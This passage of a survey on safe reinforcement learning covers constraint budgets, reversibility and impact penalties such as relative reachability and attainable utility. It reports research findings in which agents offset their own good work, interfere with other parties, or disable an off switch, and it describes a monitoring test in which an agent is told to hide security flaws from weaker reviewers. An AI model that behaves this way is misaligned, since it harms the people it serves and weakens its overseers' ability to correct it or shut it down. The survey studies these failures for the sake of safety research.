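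The tests used a simulated drone that should not rise too far above its target height and a simulated building that should stay at a comfortable temperature. The new method's total excess was 6 to 9 times lower than that of two methods that accumulate signed violations. On the drone, those two methods took about 10,000 runs to settle, and more than half of their excess came from that phase, while the new method settled within 1,000 runs. These results are encouraging, but the violations in both tests are temporary, and the problem is simpler than full reinforcement learning because the supervisor makes only one choice per run.

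Even these stricter theorems measure how far a policy's average cost exceeds the budget. An agent that always does two jobs fast and two slowly loses one plot on average, which matches the budget of one plot, so its total excess is zero. Yet a quarter of its runs lose two plots, which adds up to about 250 plots over budget in 1,000 runs. Pandit and colleagues mention that one could instead count the overruns of individual outcomes, which they call a different and pessimistic constraint. That constraint is the right one when harm is permanent and each run has a strict limit.

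### Constrained policy optimisation, controllers and Safety Gym

Practical algorithms for robots rarely come with such theorems, but their designers have also tried to prevent the overshoot. Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. At each update, CPO searches policies close to the current one for the one with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated harm within the limit. This amounts to working out a new penalty each time, so the penalty does not have to rise gradually from zero. The agent can still exceed the limit if the estimates are wrong.

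Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) kept the penalty multiplier but adjusted it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard engineering device. The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated violation, while a PID controller also responds to the size of the latest violation and to how fast the cost is changing. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) write in *CRAX* that the controller is meant to damp the multiplier's overshoot.

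In the four-job case, suppose the penalty weight is 0.04 times the accumulated violation plus 4 times the latest one. It reaches 8 after 100 runs instead of 200, which halves the early excess. But a faster response can't by itself stop an agent from jumping between two extremes. This agent still alternates, and the penalty weight now swings between about 0 and 8.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym and used it to compare CPO with ordinary multiplier methods. It contains 18 simulated environments with constraints, in which one of three robots has to reach places, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. The limit was an average of 25 steps with unsafe contact per run of 1,000 steps.

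They also proposed measuring harm during training as the total cost divided by the total number of steps. They argued against counting only the cost above the limit, because equal costs usually mean equal danger, whether or not they fall within the limit. This is a good argument when all the runs draw on one reserve. They acknowledged that long training can hide a bad start in the average, and that wild swings can give the same average as steady behaviour. Both happen in the four-job case, where the average falls from 2 plots per run after 200 runs to 1.02 after 10,000. Reporting the total cost as well as the average would deal with the first problem.

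The results below are averages over all 18 environments, given as a share of the result for PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the cost.

| Method | Reward at the end | Excess at the end | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO, a related algorithm, with a multiplier | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

CPO earned far more reward than the multiplier methods but exceeded the limit in nearly every environment, which contradicted the original CPO results. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors. The multiplier methods ended close to the limit but lost most of the reward. On the four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned essentially no reward.

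Keeping to the limit also permitted a lot of harm. The simpler robots trained for ten million steps, so an agent that met the limit exactly in every run would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues noted that standard methods without a memory of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

### What CRAX found in 2026

CRAX is a similar, more recent benchmark that runs entirely on a graphics processor. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of eight algorithms ten times, for 500 million steps each time, again with a cost limit of 25 per run. They called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test runs stayed below the limit.

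| Method | How it treats cost | Safe at the end | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with a PID controller | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Remaining budget in the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits on each policy update | 83% | 6 |
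| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

The last two columns cover the 24 combinations of task and level. The final column counts those where the method earned the most reward of any safe method. The plain multiplier was the most reliable at the end of training but rarely earned the most reward. The Sauté wrapper did badly despite its theorem about the best policy, and on most tasks it behaved much like plain PPO.

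Tomilin and colleagues measure harm during training by cumulative violation, which they define as the average excess over the limit across all of training, divided by the limit. Periods when the cost is below the limit count as zero, and a value of 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the limit. In the four-job case, the value is 0.6 after 1,000 runs and approaches 0.5, whereas the average signed violation approaches zero.

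They report this measure for four of the methods on the easiest level. P3O learned fastest overall, but had the most cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks. On the task where a humanoid robot must keep to a speed limit, P3O's value was above 1, so its average overshoot was larger than the entire budget. As intended, the PID controller led to less violation than the plain multiplier on every task where either exceeded the budget.

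On the same speed-limit task, all four methods were safe at the end of training, but three had exceeded the limit earlier, which a table of final results can't show. In two of the navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to discover what is unsafe before it can avoid it. In two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, but even plain PPO ended training within the limit on those tasks.

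The measure uses average costs in test runs, so it misses single bad runs and doesn't directly count the harm in the runs the agent learned from. But it is based on more repetitions than the Safety Gym results, where Ray and colleagues trained each agent three times per environment. In CRAX, the margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three repetitions and 22% with five. The gap between CPO and the multiplier methods in Safety Gym is probably too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the small differences between the two multiplier methods.

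### What a promise of little harm assumes

Some methods promise no violation at all during learning, or none after an early phase. Such promises depend on knowing something in advance.

The most common requirement is a known safe action or policy. Pandit and colleagues point out that bandit methods with zero violation rely on one. Suppose the designer tells the agent in the reserve that slow work destroys nothing and that no job destroys more than one plot. From its first run, the agent can then work fast until it loses a plot and slowly after that. It never exceeds its budget of one plot, even though it doesn't know how risky fast work is. Without information like the designer's, no algorithm can guarantee in general that the agent stays within its budget. For example, if the budget is zero and the agent doesn't know which speed is harmful, it may exceed the budget on its first job.

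An algorithm can instead look for a safe policy first. In one theorem of *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent begins with an estimation phase in which its policies may be unsafe. With high probability, every later policy is safe, so the total excess doesn't depend on how long training continues. "Zero violation" describes only the period after the estimation phase. If that phase took 200 runs of fast work, the agent would have destroyed 200 plots too many.

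Most of these theorems also assume that some policy stays strictly below the budget. Slow work does so in the four-job case, with a margin of one plot. A budget of zero leaves no margin, because harm can't be negative, so the theorems don't cover a complete ban on some kind of harm. Several algorithms also need to know the size of the margin, because they use it to cap the penalty per unit of harm. When Pandit and colleagues deliberately set this cap too low in the building experiment, discomfort stayed at almost three times the budget for the entire test. A very small margin can also slow learning, as it did on the drone when they set the budget just above the lowest overshoot that any choice of controllers could achieve.

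Other methods need to know how the environment behaves. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that are safe now from states that will stay safe under the agent's policy. A machine rolling down a slope has done no damage yet, but it may already be going too fast to stop before the stream. To avoid such states, the agent has to know where they begin, and without a model of its environment it doesn't know this in advance. The same problem arises when the agent is allowed to explore only where it can find a way back.

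The guarantees proved by Müller and colleagues and by Zuo and colleagues also don't apply to the robots in Safety Gym and CRAX. The proofs are for environments with a finite number of states and actions, where the algorithm can count how often it has tried each action in each state. The robots in these benchmarks instead move continuously and learn with neural networks.

### What training in simulation solves

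In a simulator, losing 400 plots while the penalty rises does no real harm. Simulation also makes long training possible. One PPO run of 500 million steps on the simulated arm in CRAX took 13 minutes, while a real arm acting every 0.02 seconds, as the simulated one does, would need about 116 days nonstop. If a simulator reproduces a task faithfully, there is little reason to let the agent do its early learning in the real world.

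A simulator may not match the real environment. Suppose a fast job destroys a plot half the time in the simulator but three times in four in the real reserve. An agent that learned to do two jobs fast will lose 1.5 plots per run on average instead of one. An agent that learned to work fast until it loses a plot will still keep to its budget, because it responds to actual losses. A policy that tracks its remaining budget is therefore less affected when the chance of damage is higher than in the simulator, but no policy can learn from a simulator to avoid damage that the simulator leaves out.

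Teaching an agent the task first and the limit afterwards doesn't work reliably either. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents without a limit, then continued training with a safe algorithm. On the hardest version of the arm task, all but one of the methods ended up over the limit. The approach helped on another task, where agents trained with the limit from the start had been too cautious to use their budget.

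If the agent keeps learning after it leaves the simulator, it can start with the penalty for harm it learned there, so most of the necessary increase has already happened. But that penalty is correct only if the real reserve has the same rewards and risks as the simulator. Suppose fast work earns 12 in the real reserve instead of 10. The correct penalty is then 12, and an agent that arrives with a penalty of 8 will work fast for another 100 runs while the penalty rises. It will destroy 200 real plots in that time, twice what the budget allows.

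## How can an agent be charged for harm that nobody listed?

The methods described so far respond only to harm that somebody recorded as a cost, so they would miss the stream silting up after the machine packs down its bank. To catch unlisted harm, researchers have looked for a feature that most kinds of damage share. The oldest idea is that damage makes it hard to return to an earlier state.

### Always being able to return

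Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, rejected the usual assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake, because most physical systems would break long before the agent had explored them. They proposed a condition on the agent's policy instead. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time T. The policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy that would then bring the agent back to its starting state, s₀, with at least that probability:

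P(the agent gets back to s₀ after a recall at time T) ≥ δ

The probability covers both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about its environment, so a single return policy has to work on most of the terrains that fit the agent's observations. Suppose the only way out of a valley is either the left fork or the right fork, with equal probability, and the wrong fork is a trap. A way back exists, but the agent has only an even chance of taking it, so with δ at 0.9 it has to stay out of the valley.

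Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The agent computes the best return policy, then solves a constrained decision process whose constraint is a lower bound on the probability of return. This method uses the same tools as a budget on plots, including the linear programme over occupancy measures, but nobody has to list any harms.

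They tested this on a simulated rover exploring a map of two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. Without the condition, it soon got stuck in one. With δ at 0.98, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain, and with δ at 0.70 about eleven times as much. Setting δ to 1 was impossible, because no policy could rule out every accident.

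The state in this test was the rover's position, so the condition protected the rover but not the ground it drove over. A rover that has flattened ten plots can still return to its starting position. Protecting the reserve requires a starting state that includes the condition of the plots and the stream.

The ability to return also isn't enough to keep the machine itself safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, a 2016 paper, simulated a rover in the same region of Mars. A rover that checked only whether it could return explored unsafely, because its model treated every state as reachable. Another, which ignored the need to return, quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. The method that checked both safety and the ability to return explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

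### Learning to undo the task

These rovers planned with an explicit model of the terrain. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the agent instead learns a forward policy, which does the task, and a reset policy, which earns reward for returning the environment to a state like the start. Before taking a forward action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is roughly the probability that the reset would succeed. When the estimate is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and starts resetting. A person steps in only if the reset policy keeps failing.

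In a small grid with traps, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without making the agent take longer to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck eventually earned the same reward as with standard training but needed half as many resets. A simulated robot running on top of a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and earned more reward.

However, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, the agent still has to experience some failures before it learns to avoid them. This is acceptable if a person can put the puck back on the table, but nobody can reset a reserve by hand.

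The two earlier objections to banning irreversible acts, that the ban forbids useful changes and ignores the size of the damage, also apply here. If one of the machine's jobs is to fell a dead tree, no reset policy can put the tree back. Eysenbach and colleagues also treat every manual reset as equally bad, although they note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own cost, but then somebody has to list the kinds.

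### What to compare the present state with

An impact penalty is meant to avoid both problems. Krakovna and colleagues describe it as a combination of two choices. The baseline, s′, is the condition with which the designer compares the actual state. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference into a number. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where β is the weight of the penalty. As in the omelette example, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. A deviation measure can also give larger numbers for larger damage.

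The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works if the agent is the only source of change. But if beavers fell trees along the stream, the reserve moves away from its starting state and the agent incurs a penalty, which gives it a reason to drive the beavers off. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the run. For example, if beavers fell trees that they would have felled anyway, the agent is not penalized for the lost trees. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing only on its latest step.

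Suppose the machine destroys a plot on step 3 and a storm floods another on step 5. On step 6, both plots are intact in the starting-state baseline, so the agent is penalized for both losses. In the inaction baseline, only the flooded plot is lost, so the agent is penalized only for the destroyed one. In the stepwise baseline, both plots are lost, so the agent receives no penalty on step 6, although it was penalized for the destroyed plot on step 3.

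"Doing nothing" can mean several things. Krakovna and colleagues report that an earlier proposal for low-impact AI, by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), compared the world with one in which nobody ever switches the system on. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare it with one in which the agent is running but always takes an action with no effect. These two worlds can differ a lot. If nobody had switched on the machine in the reserve, the owners might have sent a crew with chainsaws, whereas if it were on but idle, they might still be waiting for it to start.

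Doing nothing can also be a disastrous default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills. A penalty measured against this default therefore doesn't apply when the agent drives well but spills the coffee. Following the road would be a better default, but that kind of default is hard to define for every task at once.

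The stepwise baseline also misses damage that takes time to appear. Suppose a plot dies a week after the machine drives over it. Right after the machine drives over it, the plot is still alive, as it would be if the machine had done nothing. When the plot dies a week later, it would have died even if the machine had done nothing on that step, so the baseline already includes its death. To catch such damage, the designer has to simulate the agent doing nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compare the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step, with less weight on later steps. The simulation requires a model that can predict the delayed damage.

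### How to measure the difference

Krakovna and colleagues build their measures on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ_r at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ_r at 1, distance doesn't matter and R is just the probability of ever getting there.

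Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

d_UR = 1 − R(s_t; s′_t)

If the agent can't get back at all, the penalty is 1, however much damage it has done. Relative reachability instead averages over every state s that the environment could be in, and asks how much harder each one has become to reach:

d_RR = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. Attainable utility replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which needn't have anything to do with the agent's task:

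d_AU = (1/|R|) Σ_r |V_r(s′_t) − V_r(s_t)|

Here |R| is the number of auxiliary reward functions, and V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if r were its only goal. Krakovna and colleagues credit this measure to Turner and colleagues, who built on relative reachability.

Suppose a reserve has four plots and the state records only which plots are intact, giving 16 possible states. The agent can destroy any plot but cannot restore one, so it can reach all 16 states when every plot is intact, and each lost plot halves that number. The table compares the measures without discounting, using a baseline in which all four plots are intact. For attainable utility, it uses four auxiliary reward functions, one per plot, each of which gives a reward of 1 if its plot is intact at the end.

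| Plots destroyed | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 15/16 | 1 |

The unreachability penalty is the same whether one plot is lost or four. The relative reachability penalty grows with each plot lost, but by less each time. The attainable utility penalty here is exactly proportional to the number of plots lost, but only because the auxiliary rewards match the plots one for one, so someone must have identified the plots beforehand.

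Adding the stream, which is either clear or silted up, doubles the number of states to 32. Silting it up makes half of them unreachable, so relative reachability gives the agent a penalty of 1/2. The main attraction of the method is that nobody had to list this harm. But this works only if the state includes the stream, and the penalty is the same as for the first plot even if people care far more about the stream. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could weight the states, using weights learned from human feedback.

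### Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of these baselines and measures in small grid worlds, each designed to expose one kind of bad behaviour.

In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and should leave the dish alone, but it can reach the goal just as quickly if it knocks the dish off the belt. In Vase, a belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt. It should then leave the vase where it is, but it can put it back on the belt and let it break. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever, while a slightly longer path leaves it where the agent can still move it.

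The agent trained for 10,000 runs under each penalty, and Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 repetitions. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. The table lists the environments in which each combination failed.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box, and Vase if discounted | Box |
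| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, in most versions | None |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase, in most versions | None |

In Sushi, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline, because the agent took the dish away to stop the person from eating it. Unreachability avoided this only because its penalty had no effect on the agent's choices. The penalty was always 1, since the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did.

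In Vase, several penalties scored 0 with the inaction baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Relative reachability avoided this if it ignored distance and counted only losses of reachability, because taking the vase off the belt then brought no penalty to offset.

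In Box, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. Even on the careful path, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both paths therefore got the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box, so only Box shows a penalty preventing damage the agent would otherwise have done. The other two environments mainly test whether the penalty creates a new problem.

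The scores also depend on how Krakovna and colleagues chose β. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance. They measured performance with a function, hidden from the agent, that captured what the designer wanted. A designer who had such a function for a real reserve could use it as the reward. The successes therefore show that a good weight existed, but not that a designer could have found it. The failures are more informative, because a combination that scored 0 did so even with the best of the eight weights.

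Another test let the agent disable an off switch that would otherwise end its run early. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led the agent to disable the switch if they counted only decreases, because staying on increased what the agent could reach and increases went unpenalized. When the penalties counted changes in either direction, the agent left the switch alone. But penalizing increases also discourages improvements people want, such as clearing a blocked path.

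### Leaving room for the next task

Relative reachability works in these tests, but the formula doesn't explain why people should care about reachability. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar penalty from the assumption that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it.

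The agent in this method earns an extra reward for how well it could do a future task, starting from the state in which it leaves the environment. Each future task is to reach a goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the agent could reach the goal in n steps, the task is worth γⁿ. The extra reward is the average of these values, multiplied by a weight. The older requirement of reversibility is the special case in which the only possible future task is to return to the start.

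This reward creates a new incentive for interference. Someone who eats the sushi makes every future task involving the sushi impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The future task now pays only when both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the task is worth

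γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γ^n′).

With γ at 0.9, a goal that the imaginary agent could reach in five steps is worth at most 0.59, even if the real agent could reach it in three. A goal that the imaginary agent could never reach, such as one that involves sushi someone has already eaten, is worth 0 whatever the real agent does. In a deterministic environment, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that, in such an environment, an agent with no task can't get more reward than it would by following the default.

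In their grid worlds, a reward for reversibility failed when the task required an irreversible action. With the future-task reward, the agent interfered with the sushi when the reward had no default policy, and avoided both interference and side effects when it had one. They set the weight as high as possible while still letting the agent finish its task. This is more practical than tuning on a hidden measure of performance, because a designer can usually tell whether the task gets done.

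The 2020 paper also reverses the earlier advice about baselines. Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop. When it opens the door, the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With stepwise inaction, the agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. If the baseline is instead a world where the agent did nothing from the start, the vase stays intact there, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

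Neither inaction baseline is right in every case. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted makes it close the door it opened, but also makes it put the rescued vase back on the belt. Comparing step by step stops it from putting the vase back, but lets it leave the door open. Closing the door and returning the vase both undo effects of the agent's earlier actions, and neither baseline contains information about which effects people wanted.

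### Learning what can't be undone, and pricing what can

Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, because the exact version needs the reachability of every state from every other. A reserve with 20 plots has about a million states, and so about a trillion pairs. The inaction baselines also need a model of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, avoid both requirements. They train a neural network to give each state a number, h(s), that on average rises as much as possible from one step to the next, with a limit on how large the numbers can get. The data come from an agent that acts at random. Such an agent sometimes breaks vases but never repairs them, so states with more broken vases tend to come later and get higher numbers. Changes that happen equally often in both directions cancel out.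 The agent's reward is then

r_t − β · max(h(s_t) − h(s_{t−1}), 0).

Rahaman and colleagues report that breaking a hundred vases raised h about a hundred times as much as breaking one. If the same held in the reserve, the penalty for losing four plots would be four times the penalty for losing one, whereas under relative reachability it is less than twice as large.

The numbers depend on who collected the data. If the data came from a craftsman who repairs broken pottery, states with more broken vases would come earlier and get lower numbers, so the agent would be penalized for repairing them. A random agent avoids this problem because it is too clumsy to repair anything, but it may never reach large parts of a complicated environment. In a real reserve, it would also destroy plots while collecting the data. Because there is no baseline, the penalty also covers irreversible changes that others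 make, which again gives the agent an incentive to drive off the beavers.

Canonaco and colleagues, whose shopping agent appeared earlier, grade actions by the cost of undoing them. They tested 1,871 actions from a standard set of planning problems, first with a cost of 1 for every action. They found a possible way back for 900 of them. For 383 of these, they could guarantee a return at a cost of no more than 2. For another 506, they could guarantee an eventual return but with no upper limit on its cost, and nearly all of these came from a single problem about air travel. They proved that 158 actions were irreversible and couldn't classify the other 813.

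Some of those 813 may be easy to undo, since the method searches only for ways back that involve a limited set of variables. It also requires knowing every possible outcome of every action in advance, and a learning agent usually lacks that knowledge. A designer who had it could reasonably charge the agent for repairable damage according to how much it takes to undo. That charge wouldn't help with the plots, because an action gets the same label whether it destroys one plot or ten.

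### Attainable utility in SafeLife

For some years the main evidence for impact penalties came from grid worlds with a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a set of larger environments, to provide a harder test. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large environments that change on their own.

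SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid, creates or destroys cells, and earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. The grid also contains green cells, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of a run with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Disturbances can spread, so the damage from one careless step may take a while to develop.

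Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation (AUP) to four SafeLife tasks. The agent's reward was

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where n is the number of auxiliary reward functions, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i after taking action a. The agent therefore pays for actions that change its ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing on that step.

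Earlier versions used many random auxiliary reward functions. Turner and colleagues used only one, and didn't design it by hand. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it observed into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how to collect that reward before it started training on the task with the penalty.

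The table compares the results with those of PPO trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Building patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These results were a large advance on those from the toy environments, and they suggest that avoiding side effects doesn't always reduce reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary function was enough because destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve. But using four or eight functions didn't bring the improvement they expected from their earlier work, and they couldn't explain why.

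They also tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. In tasks without random new cells, this matched or beat AUP on side effects but usually earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. This fits the general weakness of the starting-state baseline, which works better when only the agent changes the environment.

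The results have several limits. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training. In separate experiments on the first task with the standard settings, the agent caused just over half of PPO's side effects, so the 28% may partly reflect the choice of levels. The agent became more cautious when the penalty weight was five times the standard value, and it stopped moving altogether at higher values. It also explored for its first 1.1 million steps with no penalty, so the method protects an environment only after training, when the reserve might have few plots left.

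*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which describes another method for SafeLife, points out that it is hard to define a measure of side effects that works in many different settings. SafeLife avoids this difficulty because its designers decided that green cells were what mattered, and the people scoring the agent knew this even though the agent didn't.

### Overseers in place of auxiliary goals

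*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts this penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models or any other programs that score actions. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between the overseer's score for that action and its score for a cautious default action. The agent picks the action that maximizes its own score minus λ times the penalty.

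They also adjust λ automatically, so that the designer doesn't have to guess it:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the harm observed on step t, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η is the step size. The rule is almost the same as the one training algorithms use for the multiplier on a budget. If the default action does no harm and the overseers always score other actions differently from it, the average rate of harm ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

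One test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which people have labelled the ethical violations. The main agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five overseers ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and each judged a different concern, such as harm or honesty. The default action was the available one with the fewest violations. The table gives the averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps each.

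| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than with no penalty and earned about as much reward. With a target of 5%, the violation rate slightly exceeded the target, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs, since the guarantee allows extra harm early on. In a second test, weaker models reviewed code from a stronger agent that was sometimes instructed to hide security flaws. The rate of hidden flaws again stayed close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems than without oversight.

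An overseer can object to harm that nobody listed if it recognises the harm when it scores the action. Adjusting λ is less flexible because λ responds only to measured harm. If the overseers miss the damage to the stream and the harm measure includes only plots, λ falls while the stream silts up.

Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. Like any limit on a long-run average, it also lets permanent harm add up without end.

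## Do impact penalties add up permanent harm correctly?

An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward after every step according to how much the actual state differs from a baseline. For permanent harm, the important quantity is the total penalty for each loss. This total depends on the baseline and the deviation measure, and under some common choices it is much smaller for later losses than for earlier ones.

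### One lost plot, four charges

In the four-job case, each job takes one step, and the agent receives a penalty of β at each step for every plot whose condition differs from the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, a plot destroyed on the first job counts as different after all four jobs, because it would still be intact if the agent had done nothing. The agent is therefore penalized four times for destroying a plot on the first job, but only once for destroying one on the last.

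This rewards the agent for putting off harm. With β at 3, the average penalty for working fast is 6 on the first job, 4.5 on the second, 3 on the third and 1.5 on the fourth. Working fast earns 4 more reward than working slowly, before the penalty, so the agent does the first two jobs slowly and the last two fast. In a run of a hundred jobs, it would still do only the last two fast, and would lose one plot on average. If the designer split the same hundred jobs into 25 runs of four, the agent would lose 25 plots on average.

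Penalizing early losses more heavily makes some sense, because a plot that survives three more jobs shelters animals for longer. But the penalties stop when the run ends, so an agent that destroys a plot on the last job is penalized for only one step of a permanent loss.

An endless task has no last job, so this reason for delay disappears, but the repeated penalties add up to a large sum. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total for one permanent loss is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 times the single penalty. A weight of 8 per plot then has the same effect as a one-off penalty of 800. The grid-world tests by Krakovna and colleagues wouldn't reveal this kind of difference, because they tuned β separately for each type of penalty in each environment.

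Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty for each lost plot only once, on the step when it destroys the plot, so the penalty is the same on the first job and the last. However, the plot is then missing from the baseline too. After a hundred losses, the agent is compared with a world that already lacks those plots, so the penalty does not depend on how many have been lost.

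### When the agent gains by undoing its work

Repeated penalties also give the agent a reason to undo whatever it can, including the good it was rewarded for doing. Suppose it receives a reward of 20 for closing a sluice that keeps a plot from flooding. The plot would have flooded if the agent had done nothing, so keeping it dry counts as a difference from the inaction baseline. With β at 3 and ten steps left, leaving the sluice closed brings a total penalty of 30. The agent therefore does better by collecting the reward and reopening the sluice. This is the same offsetting as putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

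The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to undo harm the agent has set in motion. Victoria Krakovna gives an example in a 2020 post that Flo summarised for the *Alignment Newsletter*. An agent is driving along a straight road, and the car keeps its speed unless the agent acts. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the agent accelerates, it receives a penalty for the predicted collision, even if it later brakes. From then on, the default outcome is hitting the pedestrian, so the agent receives no further penalty for running the light but probably does for stopping.

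Krakovna proposes going back to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent earns reward in every state where the task remains done. In the reserve, the designer could give a reward of 4 for each step the plot stays dry, instead of a single reward of 20. The reward of 4 exceeds the penalty of 3, so the agent leaves the sluice closed.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this remedy. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm. Suppose the designer sets the reward at 7 per step instead of 4, to be safe. If keeping one plot dry means ruining another, the penalty for the two changed plots is 6 per step, which is less than the reward, so the agent ruins the other plot. Second, many tasks have no finished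 state, because the agent earns reward gradually. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

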